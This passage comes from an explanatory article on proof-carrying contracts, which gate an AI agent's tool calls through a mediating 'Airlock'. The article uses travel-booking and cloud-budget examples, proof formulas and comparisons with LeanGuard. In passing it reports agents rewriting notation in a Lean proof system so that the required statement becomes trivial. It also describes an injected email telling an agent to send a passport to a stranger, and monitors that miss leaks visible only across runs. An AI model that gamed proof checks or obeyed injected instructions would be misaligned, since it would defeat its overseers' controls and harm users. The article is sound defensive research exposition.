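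*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) raises the general objection that a working gate guarantees only that the agent's calls are permitted. The author of the rules must separately justify the claim that these calls have safe consequences in every situation where the rules permit them. For example, it is easy to state that a self-driving car must not crash, but much harder to list every situation in which accelerating, braking or steering could lead to a crash.

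A version of one of their other examples shows how a sensible rule can fail. Suppose a company gives an agent €100 for cloud computing and lets it start jobs as long as the bill is below €100. When the bill is €88, the agent starts another job, which raises the total cost of its jobs to €90 an hour. Stopping the jobs takes up to ten minutes and can add €15 to the bill. Even if the company begins stopping them immediately, the bill can reach €103 without any call breaking the rule.

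Other violations, like an email whose wording depends on a confidential file, show up only when someone compares two runs. Suppose an agent that sends appointment reminders asks only patients with a certain diagnosis to come early. Each reminder is harmless, but anyone who sees several could work out who has the diagnosis. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) considers rules that forbid an agent's disclosures from depending on data outside its declared purpose. It proves that a monitor which reads one run at a time and never flags a compliant run can't detect any violation of this kind.

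### How proof-carrying contracts work

The contracts described so far determine which calls an agent may make. A proof-carrying contract instead sets conditions that must always hold, such as "the trip costs at most €2,000". Before each call, the agent has to prove that the call will not violate them. The idea comes from proof-carrying code, a method from 1997 in which a program comes with a proof that it is safe, and the recipient checks the proof before running the program.

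In the main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book three hotel nights and obtain a visa. The process has five steps:

1. **The parties agree on the contract.** The family's costs must stay within €2,000, including fees. The passport may go only to the consulate, and every hotel needs a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. The contract also includes a model of each tool, which describes every state that a call might lead to, including failures and changes made by others.
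2. **The agent proposes a call and attaches a proof.** It can write the proof itself or use a separate program to find one.
3. **The system works out what the agent has to prove.** This system, called the Airlock, isolates the agent and holds the passport. It derives the statement from the contract, the tool's model and the information the agent can see.
4. **A small program checks the proof.** If the proof is valid, the Airlock makes the call. Otherwise nothing runs, and the agent receives the reason and can try again.
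5. **The Airlock reads the new state and continues.** Between calls it can also act by itself, for example by ending the contract before its 30-day deadline.

The Airlock holds the agency's €300 fee from the start. Once the agent proves that it has booked all three nights and obtained the visa, the Airlock pays the agency without asking the family again. If the consulate refuses the visa or time runs out, the family gets the €300 back.

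For a call with input i, the statement in step 3 is essentially

∀s [ C(s) ∧ View(s) = v → ∃s′ D(i, s, s′) ∧ ∀s′ (D(i, s, s′) → C(s′)) ]

Here s is a possible current state while the contract is running, and v is the part of the state that the agent can see. C(s) means that all the conditions hold in s, and D(i, s, s′) means that the tool's model allows the call to lead from s to s′. The formula requires every state the call could produce to satisfy the conditions, whatever is in the part of the state that the agent can't see. The part with ∃ requires the model to allow at least one outcome. Without it, a call that the model didn't cover would count as safe, because no outcome would violate the conditions.

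The state can change while the agent is writing its proof. A request therefore specifies how many of the Airlock's own steps may pass before the call runs, and the proof must cover the changes those steps could cause.

The Airlock itself must derive the statement to be proved, because an agent could otherwise prove something irrelevant. Ciliberto and colleagues cite a case in which agents changed the notation in a system for submitting proofs in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. This kind of change can make the required statement trivial.

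### The travel budget in numbers

Each booking request contains the maximum the hotel may charge, including fees. If the family has already committed c euros and the new booking can cost up to m, the budget part of the proof reduces to c + m ≤ 2,000. Suppose the agent makes the following requests, all for hotels with high enough ratings.

| Request | Maximum charge | Total committed if it runs | Result |
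|---|---|---|---|
| night 1 | €900 | €900 | the call runs |
| night 2 | €500 | €1,400 | the call runs |
| night 3: room €580, fee €40 | €620 | €2,020 | no valid proof exists |
| night 3: another hotel | €500 | €1,900 | the call runs |

The third request would seem to fit if the agent considered only that request's price, or if it left out the fee and calculated €1,400 + €580 = €1,980. With the fee included, the required inequality is false, so a correct checker rejects any proof the agent submits.

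The calculation also depends on what the agent can see. If the contract hid the earlier bookings, the agent would know only that they came to at most €2,000. They might come to exactly €2,000, so the agent couldn't prove that any further paid booking was safe.

In the paper's example session, the agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The Airlock rejects the call because the hotel has no rating. The agent requests one from a language model that both parties chose in advance, and the hotel gets a 5. If the agent asks again, it gets the same recorded answer. Later, an injected email tells the agent to send the passport to a stranger's address, and the Airlock rejects that call too. Neither call can meet the conditions, so the Airlock doesn't have to detect the commission or the injection. The agent also never sees the passport's contents, so it can't leak a reworded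 version in another message.

### Comparison with a history rule

An ordinary gate could enforce this budget equally well, without any proofs, by keeping a running total. Ciliberto and colleagues compare their method with a cruder rule that limits each night to €600. That rule keeps the total at or below €1,800 but forbids the €900 night, even though the three bookings that run in the table cost only €1,900. A fixed limit can therefore be needlessly strict, but a running total would avoid this problem.

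The cloud-computing example makes a better case for proofs. Let b be the bill so far, r the hourly cost of all running jobs, and h the time needed to stop them. The contract in the paper requires

b + r·h ≤ B

where B is the budget. With a bill of €88 and a new rate of €90 an hour, the left-hand side is 88 + 90 × 1/6 = 103, so the agent can't prove that starting the job is safe. An ordinary gate could apply the same inequality, and in both cases somebody has to think of the money needed for stopping the jobs. But if the author of a proof-carrying contract wrote only b ≤ B, the mistake would come to light before the agent started. The Airlock requires a proof at the outset that its own actions can keep the conditions true from every permitted state. With running jobs and a bill of exactly €100, they couldn't.

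| | History rule | Proof-carrying contract |
|---|---|---|
| What people write | which calls may follow which events | conditions on the state and a model of every tool |
| Work for each call | the gate evaluates the rule | the agent finds a proof and the checker tests it |
| What it can enforce | rules that the gate can decide by itself | any precise condition on the state, if the agent can find the proofs |
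| What it guarantees | no forbidden call runs | no outcome in the tool's model breaks the conditions |
| What it relies on | complete mediation and faithful observation | both of these, accurate tool models and a correct proof checker |

A proof-carrying contract can also include rules about history, such as "no refund before approval", if its state records the relevant events. Some conditions are so complex that no program can decide for every call whether the call is safe. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that any fixed rule for such a condition must either permit an unsafe call or reject a safe one. A proof-carrying contract can accept each safe call for which the agent finds a proof, because checking a proof is easier than finding one. Many business rules, though, concern approvals, limits and matching order numbers, which an ordinary gate can decide in less than a millisecond.

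The extra effort is considerable. Someone has to describe what each tool can do, including partial failures, delayed charges and changes by other people. Ciliberto and colleagues propose reusable modules for common services, so that a payment model and its proofs could serve many contracts. The agent also has to do more work, and it can't make even a safe call if it fails to find the proof in time.

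### What the proofs cover

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the conditions hold from the start of a contract until it closes, including while a call is running, whatever calls and proofs the agent submits. Their code repository contains definitions and proofs in Lean 4, which a computer can check. The guarantee depends on assumptions about the checker, the Airlock, the tools and the agent's isolation, but not on the agent behaving well.

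In LeanGuard, Sankar and colleagues also use Lean, but they use it to prove once that their gate's decisions agree with the logical meaning of its policy. They don't prove that the calls the policy permits are safe.

A proof about a tool's effects is reliable only if the model of the tool is accurate. Suppose the three hotels agree to charge at most €1,900 in total, but one later adds a €120 cleaning fee and the family pays €2,020. Every proof was valid and the recorded total is still €1,900, but the proofs relied on a model in which hotels respect the maximum. Lean can't test whether real hotels do. That takes evidence about the hotel or the payment service, such as confirmation that the payment card declines any charge above the agreed amount.

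The contract may also omit something the parties care about. Ciliberto and colleagues describe a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates to match, so the agent can satisfy every condition and deliver a useless trip. The researchers suggest using AI systems to search for such cases before the parties sign. Judgments about text also remain difficult, because a hotel could write its description to get a better rating from the language model. Misleading advice in a permitted message would pass unless the contract set a condition on the message's content. Someone or something would then have to judge whether the message met that condition.

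The paper reports no practical trials. Its travel session is an example with simplified proofs. Ciliberto and colleagues list what a future evaluation should measure, including how long it takes to find proofs, how many calls are rejected and the total cost of useful work.

The closest evidence comes from LeanGuard's attempts to repair rejected calls. After the τ²-bench runs, Sankar and colleagues took 252 calls that the gate had refused because of an argument's value, such as the wrong payment method for a refund. A search program in Lean looked for a small change to each call and a proof that the policy would allow the changed call. It found both for 88 calls, taking a median of 2 milliseconds and at most 70. This suggests that simple proofs about tool calls can be fast. But a program could decide these policies anyway, and the agents never received the repaired calls, so the experiment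 doesn't show whether an agent could do a whole job under a proof-carrying contract.
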